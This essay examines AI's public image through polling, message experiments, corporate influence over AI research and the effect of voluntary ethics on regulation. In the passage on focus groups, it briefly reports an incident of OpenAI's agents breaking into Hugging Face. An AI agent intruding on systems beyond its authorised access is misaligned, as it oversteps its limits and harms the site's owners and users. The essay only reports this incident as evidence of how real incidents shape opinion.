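Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in the same survey, 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades and 5% expected more. Pew published the results in August but interviewed its 3,488 respondents from 22 to 28 June, so the survey can't measure any effect of Meta's film, which came out in July.

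The comparison with 2021 also doesn't show when opinion changed. The large rise in concern came before Leading the Future existed. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, and 50% were in June 2025. During the first year of these campaigns, the figure moved by two points, which could easily be sampling error.

Public opinion of data centres changed much faster. In an August 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of adults opposed new ones in their area, about 12 points more than in March. In a Gallup poll, three-quarters of respondents opposed large data centres nearby.

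Trust in the industry's reassurances was low before the summer's commercials. For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people in March how much they trusted leaders in government and technology who say AI "will create economic productivity that benefits everyone". 36% trusted them and 56% did not. For leaders who say AI "will not cause widespread job losses", 26% trusted them and 67% did not. 57% called the pace of AI too fast and 2% called it too slow.

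The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. Blue Rose found 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic about "the future development" of AI, but 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic about its long-term impact on society. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accused Blue Rose of burying the first result and leading with a question about AI smarter than humans, which 69% expected to be mostly harmful. The complaint about emphasis is fair, but ITIF goes too far in calling only the first result "actual public sentiment", because people can like the idea of better technology and still expect AI to hurt them.

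Voters also resisted one of the industry's main arguments against regulation. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter rules even when told that America might lose its lead to China.

### Why low approval doesn't prove that the advertising failed

Companies spend more on their image when people dislike them. Opposition to data centres jumped between March and August, before Build American AI's campaign began at the end of August. The rise in both advertising and opposition over the year therefore does not by itself show that the commercials annoyed people.

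The same problem affects comparisons between states. If the group chose Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas because opposition there was growing quickly, those states may look worse in November than states without the commercials, even if the commercials helped.

Advertising can also work while opposition grows. Suppose that 50% of people oppose data centres in spring, and that rising electricity bills would have pushed this to 58% by autumn. If commercials keep the figure to 55%, they have lowered opposition by three points, but polls would still show a five-point rise since spring.

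This reasoning can't defend every campaign, because an industry can always claim that opinion would have been worse without one. The polls show that the campaigns have not made Americans enthusiastic about AI, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. But only a randomised experiment could show whether an advertisement changed anyone's mind.

### What happened when researchers randomised the message

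Experiments of this kind suggest that a short message in favour of AI changes opinion very little. In a study published in 2021, Bingaman and colleagues showed some respondents one sentence about AI's power to improve lives, and others one sentence about its dangers. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw neither, 59% after the positive sentence and 55% after the negative one. A researcher would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real one-point effect with a single yes-or-no question.

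Longer messages may do more. In May 2024, researchers gave some of 3,165 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits and gave others one on its risks. They concluded that the article people read strongly influenced their beliefs about AI. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) reports that telling people what scientists agree on raised support for AI research indirectly, by making them more hopeful. This indirect effect is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same message may also lower support in another way.

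Warnings have had clearer effects. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues questioned 97 Americans before and after they read extracts from three articles about AI's dangers. The readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the change in their view of AI's effect on society was about 147,000, meaning that the results were that many times more likely if opinions had moved than if they had not. This figure measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The results were inconclusive on loss of human control, the subject of many such warnings.

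The design has weaknesses. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers with their earlier ones, but they asked different questions about safety testing the second time, so harder questions could explain part of that result. They also paid people $16.50 and tested their comprehension after each article, so participants had reason to read more carefully than most people watch a commercial.

Engagious' focus groups suggest that real incidents persuade people of AI's dangers better than executives' warnings do. In July its script cited warnings from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, which convinced liberals but not conservatives. In August it replaced them with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people in both groups took the danger more seriously. Engagious did not assign the scripts at random and changed other parts of them too, so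 this is only weak evidence. If the effect is real, companies may struggle to reassure the public through advertising after such an incident.

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about AI causing human extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. A film about AI's benefits might similarly raise hopes without reducing worry, but researchers would have to test that.

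A message can also win support without being true. Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its sample script includes the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. The test measured support for a party rather than beliefs about AI, but it shows that critics of the industry, like the industry itself, can benefit from exaggeration.

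None of these experiments used Meta's film or Anthropic's commercial. Meta is unusually well placed to run one, since it sells advertisers a service that withholds an advertisement from a random group of users and then surveys both groups. If Meta used this service for "The future is for everyone", it already has evidence of whether the film changed people's opinions.

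## Does company money change what researchers study?

Meta can test its advertising in private and publish the results only if it likes them. AI companies have much the same freedom over research on their own products. They also employ many of the people who study AI's harms and fund some of the university research on them. Journalists, campaigners and legislators rely on this research for evidence, so a company that influenced it could change the risk debate without having to persuade voters.

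### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

The best-documented interference with AI research happened at Google. In December 2020, the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described a new review for papers on "sensitive topics", which three employees said had begun that June. Google already checked papers for trade secrets, but now it also asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as facial analysis or software that sorts people by race, gender or politics. Other sensitive topics included the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

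In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see next on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they did not have to hide "the real challenges". Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version says that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.

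In another case, reviewers had the researchers soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The remaining paper showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 email exchanges with reviewers, the researchers published this result but removed a discussion of how reproducing this material might break copyright and European privacy law.

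Google's lawyers had an ordinary reason to want the discussion of legal risk removed, since anyone suing the company could have quoted it. But the edit made the paper less useful to the public. Other specialists could work out the risk without that discussion, but a legislator's assistant might not be able to.

Three papers are a small part of Google's output. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Reuters attributed the "positive tone" remark to one manager reviewing one paper, although critics have described it as a general order. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), for example, says Google gives this instruction to "its scientists". Google's review process did apply generally, though, and outsiders can't tell how many projects researchers dropped because they expected trouble. Margaret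 Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, warned of "a serious problem of censorship".

### Two accounts of Timnit Gebru's departure

Gebru left Google in the same month, after a dispute over the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". She was already well known for research showing that facial recognition is less accurate for women and people of colour. The new paper criticised large language models, which Google used in its search engine.

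MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four main concerns in a draft paper about large language models. Training the models takes so much energy and money that it favours rich organisations. The models learn abusive language from collections of text too large for anyone to check. Their fluent writing can fool people. Finally, companies influence the research agenda, because their enthusiasm for these models draws researchers away from other approaches, such as models that need less data.

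Dean told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also complained that the authors had given reviewers only a day instead of the two weeks Google requires, Fortune (2020) reported. According to Dean, Gebru said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and Google declined. Gebru says that Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish. According to Information Age, she wrote that she "hadn't resigned" but had asked for "simple conditions" and planned to respond after her holiday. Google cut off her email before she came back.

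Both sides agree that managers objected to the paper and that Gebru set conditions. Whether she resigned matters for employment law, but to judge Google's influence on research, we need to know whether it objected for scholarly or commercial reasons. The evidence mostly counts against Google. The draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though it argued that these were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's own reviewers could also have asked for missing references. Dean may sincerely have thought the paper one-sided, but if Google demanded more balance from a paper criticising one of its main technologies than from other papers, it was protecting its own interests.

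Google failed to suppress the paper, which came out in March 2021 and probably found more readers because of the dispute. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Emily Bender, a co-author with tenure at the University of Washington, still feared "a chilling effect" on research into AI ethics. She would not name her remaining co-authors to a journalist in case they suffered. If other company researchers chose safer subjects after seeing what happened to Gebru, outsiders would probably never know.

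### What OpenAI has reportedly left unpublished

More recent reports concern OpenAI. After the board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it emerged that he had rebuked board member Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company, according to Fortune (2024). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, summarising a Wired investigation, reports that OpenAI became "more guarded" about publishing its economists' negative findings, including data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this. One, Tom Cunningham, joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangers.

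Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises a spring 2026 New York Times report by Jasmine Sun. Anonymous sources told Sun that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's lobbying, had stopped or sidelined research on five subjects: AI's environmental impact, the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT, the gap between cities and the countryside, how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Her sources described a blunter rule, that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution.

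We don't know what these studies would have found, and Lehane may have been right to doubt some of them. Saunders concedes that long-run forecasts about a technology this new are premature. But Lehane's comparison with physics is a poor fit for the other subjects. Counting how many women use ChatGPT is not theoretical, and OpenAI is one of the few organisations with the data to do it. If the company does wait to publish until it has a solution, it will withhold findings that might help others find one.

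OpenAI still publishes research on jobs. According to Morningstar, OpenAI's economists reported in April 2026 that 18% of American jobs were at "relatively higher risk" of elimination in the near term, and that even these were more likely to change or expand than to disappear. That may be correct, but readers who suspect OpenAI of holding back worse findings have reason to give even an honest, reassuring result less weight than it deserves.

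Anthropic has published some unflattering research about its own product. It reported that some users regretted letting Claude guide personal decisions, and that junior engineers who used Claude in an experiment finished their tasks not much faster and understood the work less well. Saunders points out that publishing bad results is part of Anthropic's brand, and that the company withholds other information. The findings are no less useful to outsiders even if Anthropic benefits from publishing them.

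### How companies can influence research without changing a result

A company that rewrites a finished paper risks a leak. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes less obvious methods of influencing research, most of which involve no fraud. The paper covers both AI and social media, but nearly all its evidence comes from Meta and X, so any given method may not have been documented in AI research.

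The simplest method is to keep a finding inside the company. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, showed that the company had studied Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. Four Meta employees later told Congress that the company had deleted evidence about children's safety in virtual reality. Meta said any such deletions would have protected minors' privacy. For AI, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite only Gebru's case. They present her side as fact and say she refused to retract "published work", although the paper had not yet been published. The reports about OpenAI are newer and more relevant, but the most detailed one relies on anonymous sources.

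Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compare technology companies with ExxonMobil. In the late 1970s the oil company's scientists accurately forecast global warming, but in public the company went on to stress how uncertain the science was. The comparison is a useful warning that a company may know more than it admits, but it doesn't describe AI companies well, because nobody has produced an internal forecast from OpenAI or Google that contradicts what the company tells the public. Several AI company leaders have been openly alarmed about the gravest risk, including Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The comparison would be much closer if a leaked OpenAI forecast predicted mass unemployment while the company was reassuring workers.

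Companies can also publish selectively. Facebook employees have published research suggesting that the site helps people grieve, vote and live longer. All of it may be true. But suppose a company runs ten studies, of which six find a benefit and four find a harm, and it publishes all six but only one of the four. Benefits then appear in 86% of the published studies but only 60% of the studies the company ran. AI companies publish research on benefits to farming, medicine and science, but to show that they publish selectively, we would need to know what they left out.

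Another way is to design a study so that it is likely to give a welcome answer. Scientists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta's researchers used a looser limit of 10% in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being. A later collaboration between Meta and academics found that people who left Facebook before the 2020 election were slightly less likely to vote for Trump. Taken alone, the result passed the usual test, at 1.5%. But the researchers were testing many outcomes, some of which would pass by chance. After correcting for this, they got 7.6% and called the result not significant, though it would have met the 10% limit used in the well-being study.

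I find this example less damning than Bak-Coleman and colleagues do. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but the well-being study dates from 2010, when researchers in many fields were less careful about this. Their complaint about the election project is stronger. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the project, and the researchers did not disclose them when they published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while inspectors measure its pollution. They give no example of biased design from AI research.

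A company can change the mix of published research without biasing any study, by funding researchers who already lean its way. This is called industrial selection. Imagine 100 researchers who each write two papers a year. Half want to fix biased software and half want to ban some uses of it, so their papers divide evenly. A company then gives grants to 25 of those who want to fix it, and with more staff and computers they each write four papers a year. Now 60% of the papers are about fixing the software, although nobody has changed their mind. The funded researchers may also win more promotions and train more students. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say something similar happened in research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, where companies supported scientists whose methods tended to find the drugs safe. They do not document a case in AI.

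A company can control the data that independent researchers need. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many of them used to study what spread on its platforms. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Meta took almost two years to deliver a large data set to academics. They had published several papers before they learned that it left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified.

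AI companies have similar control over records of how people use their products. Outsiders can test ChatGPT more easily than Facebook's feed, by asking it thousands of career questions and studying its answers. But they can't see what real users ask or whether those users follow the advice, so if OpenAI did drop the career study, nobody else could fully replace it.

### How many AI researchers have taken company money?

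Abdalla and Abdalla tried to measure how common company funding is among academics. They listed 267 computer science research professors at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) and searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020.

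Of the 33 ethics researchers whose funding sources were known, 19 (58%) had received company money. Another 16 had not published enough information to tell. The share among all 49 would be 39% if none of those 16 had taken company money and 71% if all of them had.

Among professors who worked on AI in general, 48 of the 83 with known funding, also 58%, had received company money. Those who wrote about ethics were about as likely as the rest to get some, so these figures don't show that companies were courting their critics.

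Abdalla and Abdalla also used a broader measure that includes funding during graduate school and any past job with one of the companies. By that measure, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had a tie, compared with 75 of 85 in AI generally. I wouldn't make much of this difference, since the groups are small and the measure counts even a summer internship many years earlier.

The paper overstates its main result when it says that 58% of these professors "are looking to Big Tech for money". The figure includes anyone who ever received an award, whether or not they wanted another. It also doesn't show whether the money came before or after a professor's work on ethics, or whether it affected that work. Abdalla and Abdalla say most researchers mean well, and that they cannot prove any intention to influence academia. They still argue that funding distorts research, because professors who need grants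 will choose questions the funder likes.

Company money plausibly changes what researchers study, and Google has used similar reasoning against a critic. When a group called Campaign for Accountability criticised it, Google objected that the group took money from Oracle, a rival. Some academics think that peer review prevents such influence, but Abdalla and Abdalla point out that medicine has peer review too, and researchers there have repeatedly found that industry money biases results. Reviewers also see only the papers that get written, so they can't correct for research that was never done.

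An independent team could measure the effect of company money by following researchers who narrowly won or narrowly lost the same company grant, since the two groups should be much alike. If the winners later wrote less often about banning products, the grant would be the likely reason. Companies have the lists of applicants and could give them to the team.

Abdalla and Abdalla build their argument around tobacco. In 1954 cigarette companies set up a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the effects of smoking. Lawyers usually controlled the grants. They rejected proposals that accepted that smoking is dangerous, and sought out work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in 1990,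 jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported, offered as proof of the industry's social responsibility.

This history shows how a funder can mislead the public with honest research. But tobacco companies had little commercial use for the studies they paid for, while AI companies have an obvious innocent reason to fund academic research, since they build products from it and hire the people who do it. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that AI also does a great deal of good and that its harms are harder to measure than deaths from smoking. They also admit choosing tobacco partly for readers' "negative gut reaction" to it, which is a poor reason to choose a comparison.

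Mohamed Abdalla, who wrote the paper with his brother, called its reception "very divisive" in an interview (Williams 2021, *The paper has been very divisive*). Another conference had rejected it as "conspiratorial". That charge is unfair, because the paper says it does not prove intent, though its comparison with tobacco companies invites the charge.

### Do researchers with company ties neglect AI's harms?

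If company money discouraged work on harms, we might expect companies' own researchers to mention harms less than academics do. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 for terms such as "fairness", "privacy", "security" and "ethic". The shares of company and academic papers containing such a term differed by only about three percentage points, which they considered barely significant. They concluded that academics have no claim to ethical superiority.

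This is a useful correction to the idea that companies ignore social questions, but counting words is a crude method. A paper that praises facial recognition for improving security counts as much as one that warns against it. Hagendorff and Meding also searched the reference lists, so a paper could count because it cited another with "privacy" in the title. A search like this can't detect a change from criticism to reassurance. The three papers that Google's reviewers changed, for example, would probably have kept some of these words.

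Hagendorff and Meding found that 15% to 20% of papers with only academic authors thanked a company for money or other help. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained a conflict-of-interest statement. The field had no strong custom of including these statements, and many authors named the company in their acknowledgements, so a missing statement doesn't mean that researchers were hiding something. NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, began requiring authors to disclose financial conflicts in 2020.

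Companies may influence research more through the methods they invent than through grants. On two fashionable subjects, Hagendorff and Meding found that academics were about two years behind company researchers. Other researchers also cited company papers more often than academic papers, perhaps because companies do better work, hire academics who were already successful, or give away software that people need to cite.

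*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten conferences. The typical paper with industry funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no funding. But the type of funding predicts citations poorly. The paper reports a correlation of 0.133 and wrongly gives the share of variation explained by funding as 13.3%. The correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

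The paper's title also attributes "greater insularity" to company-funded research, meaning that its authors mostly cite one another. The results hardly support this. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers only about 2% more than average, and both of the other groups favoured papers from their own group more strongly. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of the papers acknowledged industry funding, while 51% acknowledged public or charitable funding. These are minimum figures, since some authors forget to mention a funder, and companies also help with computing power and data.

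Researchers can depend on a company without taking its money. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. Eighty-seven used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one that somebody else had already trained on a large amount of data, and companies had made nearly all of these models. When the papers cited the most recent models, datasets and best earlier results they relied on, most of the citations were to work with a company author, although only 13% of all papers published in the field that year had a company author.

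That comparison overstates the dependence. The 13% covers the field's whole archive, but 44% of the papers at this conference had a company author, so a majority of citations is much less surprising. Aitken and colleagues also say that their results do not prove corporate capture. Once a company lets people download a model, it has little control over whether they use it to praise the technology or to expose its faults. But the company still decides what else to release, and if it keeps the training data private, outsiders can measure the model's biases but will struggle to trace their source.

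None of these three studies separates research on AI's risks from the rest of the field well enough to show whether company money reduces it. A researcher could come closer to showing this by reading a sample of papers, recording which harms each one studies and whether it recommends a technical fix, a law or a ban, and then comparing papers by funder, though this would take much longer than a word search.

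### Did companies shape the field of "ethical AI"?

Rodrigo Ochigame, who criticised the Partnership on AI over California's bail law, argued in The Intercept that big technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on their products, and that universities helped them. In his view, governments could leave AI to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict and ban some uses. He argued that companies prefer the first two, and that most well-funded work on ethical AI suits this preference because it is about adjusting products rather than restricting them.

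He gives special importance to the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a $27 million programme started in January 2017 and based at the MIT Media Lab and a Harvard research centre. No company paid for it. *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* (Johnson, 2017) reports that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder, gave $10 million each. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. Harvard Law School lists the same five donors.

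Ochigame acknowledges where the money came from but points to closer links with industry. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, and the fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. The fund, Google, Facebook and Microsoft all helped pay for an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. These links gave companies a chance to influence the fund, but they don't show that it rejected work the companies disliked. The MIT Media Lab listed criminal justice among the subjects of the fund's first grants, and Ochigame's own group at the lab opposed using algorithms to jail people before trial. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, which published Ochigame's attack, so donors from the technology industry were evidently paying for some criticism of it.

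The timing also makes it hard to credit companies with creating the field. Ochigame says AI ethics "barely existed before 2017", though he acknowledges a handful of earlier papers on fairness. ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS in May 2016, before the fund or the Partnership existed, and it gave computer scientists a dispute to work on. Much of the corporate money he lists came later. Facebook gave $7.5 million for an ethics centre in Munich in January 2019, and that March Amazon joined the US National Science Foundation in a $20 million programme on fairness. Such grants probably helped the field grow, but researchers had already posed its main questions by then.

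Ochigame's best evidence that companies influenced those questions is a conversation with Cynthia Dwork, who led a 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. She was working at Microsoft at the time. Dwork told him that discriminatory advertising had long concerned her, and that managers encouraged the research because Microsoft was developing a new advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes her intentions were honest. If his account is right, this was a case of industrial selection, since Microsoft supported a sincere researcher because her question was useful to its business.

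One case can't explain a whole field, though. Computer scientists would probably have written many papers on technical fixes without any company money, because they like problems with mathematical answers and their conferences reward a new algorithm more readily than an argument for a ban. Some of the mathematics, such as the work on the conflicting standards of fairness in the COMPAS dispute, has also been inconvenient for companies. Ochigame does not count how many well-funded papers recommend adjustments and how many restrictions, so his claim about "the majority" is an informed impression.

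He also lists research institutes with industry money or leaders, including New York University's AI Now Institute, which received some of its funding from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. In 2019 the institute called for a halt to facial recognition in sensitive settings, the kind of restriction he says the companies were trying to prevent. Company money therefore doesn't always buy agreement, although it may still make institutes that depend on it more cautious.

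Ochigame also describes a January 2019 meeting he attended between Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, and Mustafa Suleyman, a founding co-chair of the Partnership on AI. According to Ochigame, both men discussed how the promotion of "AI ethics" had turned into "whitewashing", though they said their original intentions had been nobler. Neither responded to requests for comment. If they did say this, two of the movement's leading figures shared the critics' worry about how companies were using ethics in their publicity. Companies can use good research in publicity as well as bad, so the remark is weak evidence about whether they had changed the research itself.

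## Has the branding weakened or delayed regulation?

Critics who accuse companies of using ethics for publicity often suspect that their larger aim is to persuade governments that binding laws are unnecessary. The European Union and California both passed AI laws after years of voluntary promises from companies, so the promises did not prevent regulation altogether. Companies did win weaker terms and some delay, but they also lobbied officials in private, warned that they might leave and appealed to national rivalries. The evidence that these methods worked is better than the evidence that messages about AI's benefits did.

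### The theory that voluntary ethics keeps the law away

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, called ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He blamed governments as well as companies, because officials who can't or won't pass a law can announce ethical guidelines instead, and companies can present their own rules as part of the same effort. He described a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly said that the company behaved ethically. She blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

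Wagner saw a similar problem in the European Commission's plan to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter already has legal force, so he asked why the Commission did not simply apply it to AI. People cannot go to court over a violated guideline, as they can over a violated right. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them, and Wagner feared that it would act only after companies had broken the guidelines often and publicly.

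He proposed six minimum tests for voluntary ethics. An organisation should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain its decisions, keep a stable and justified list of standards, never treat ethics as a substitute for rights, and say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Google's principles fail the stability test because the company dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 without mentioning the change.

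Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, acknowledged that people had "weaponized" ethics in support of deregulation, but the title also refers to the mistake of dismissing all ethics work for that reason. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry and found that firms used ethics in considerably different ways. Bakiner (2022), in *Regulation and Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, lists keeping government regulation away, protecting the company from scandal and answering criticism as three motives for self-regulation. A company that cares only about scandal may still make a law seem less urgent, so it could delay regulation without intending to.

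### What companies would gain from each kind of law

Companies would gain different things from the three options that Ochigame described in The Intercept: no law, mild technical rules, and strict limits or bans. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require measures such as tests for bias. Washington passed such a law in 2020, sponsored by a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. The law may have forestalled a ban, but without it the state might have had no rules for the technology.

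Mild rules can suit a large company better than no rules. If a testing requirement cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on testing, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. A large company also gains if regulation makes customers trust its product more.

Companies' interests differ, though. A company that releases its models openly, as Meta long did, would gain the most from having no law, since it can't recall a model after release. IBM sells software for monitoring AI systems, so it could profit from mild rules on how its customers use them. Anthropic would gain from rules that require what it already does, since its rivals would have to spend money to catch up. A ban on facial recognition would have cost Amazon and Microsoft more than IBM, which had left most of that market by 2020. None of these companies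 would lose much from a law that left AI to voluntary principles, so critics are suspicious of the industry's enthusiasm for them.

### An experiment with plastic packaging

The closest experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voluntary programmes reduce demand for strict laws among voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, a bird conservation charity, helped the researchers reach the activists.

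In Malhotra (2019), the researchers first asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In one version companies promised to use 70% recycled plastic in their containers, and in another only 30%. The researchers also varied whether all the companies in the industry took part or only half.

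Even modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want strict laws, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. The researchers then simulated how often supporters of regulation would win. They won in 68% of cases if companies did nothing, 4% if the whole industry made the demanding promise, and 16% if it made the weak one. The weak promise therefore gave companies about four-fifths of the political benefit of the demanding one (a drop of 52 percentage points, compared with 64). Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

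AI companies have made the kind of promises that worked best in this experiment. Most of the large ones have published similar principles, and in 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted the same White House commitments, several of which they could meet easily. If legislators reacted as the people in the experiment did, they would care more about whether the whole industry had signed than about how strict the commitments were.

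There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect for AI. Most people understand what 30% recycled plastic means, but few can tell whether "appropriate testing" of a model is a serious promise. The AI industry is also harder to unite, because developers in China and small groups that release open models have little reason to sign an American pledge. The percentages come from simulations based on survey answers that people gave soon after reading about the programme, whereas legislators hear from lobbyists and campaigners for months. The first White House commitments may have reduced demand for stricter AI rules, but American voters still preferred them in the spring of 2026, nearly three years later.

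A delay also isn't always harmful. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in economics, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. The public gets protection sooner and more cheaply if companies voluntarily do what a law would have required, but it loses by waiting if they do much less. The experiment suggests that people may not notice the difference, which is the best argument for having outsiders check the promises.

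### What policy experts said about company influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about AI itself. It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts such as a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank staff, mostly in the United States. The table shows in how many interviews the experts identified each channel of influence as important.

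| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence the researchers on whom officials rely | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their systems or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
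| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as invitations to speak | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slow down the bodies that write rules or standards | 1 |

Beneficial-AI branding is mainly a form of agenda-setting and information management. One think-tank leader said companies selectively share examples of responsible AI use, partly to show "a reduced need for regulatory intervention". Another expert said voluntary policies such as Anthropic's essentially set the agenda for regulation. Companies' safety frameworks can therefore influence a law even if they don't prevent one, because officials who need a starting point may copy what companies already do.

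Many of the other agenda-setting messages had little to do with benefits. Companies told officials that regulation would help China win an arms race, or tried to move discussions into technical details, which they knew better than anyone else present. Several interviewees mentioned publicity campaigns, including a trade association's $25 million in advertising about good uses of AI, but could not say how well such campaigns worked.

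Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about their influence. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or would never be adopted. Only three discussed the possibility that companies would use regulation to keep out competitors, which is the form of capture most prominent in public debate.

These counts show what experts noticed, which may differ from what changed policy. The interviewer showed them a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have reminded some of channels they would not have raised. No interviewee worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the study has no inside account of what the companies intended. Lobbying records do show that companies had unusual access. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in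 2023. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

American agencies often publish a proposed rule or a request for information and invite anyone to comment. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 40 such consultations about AI. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and form letters. They then used language models to find the sources each comment cited.

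The study tested a theory called information capture, which holds that companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. Businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities also cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

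Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies making informal arguments and associations making legal ones. A study of only companies' own comments would miss this.

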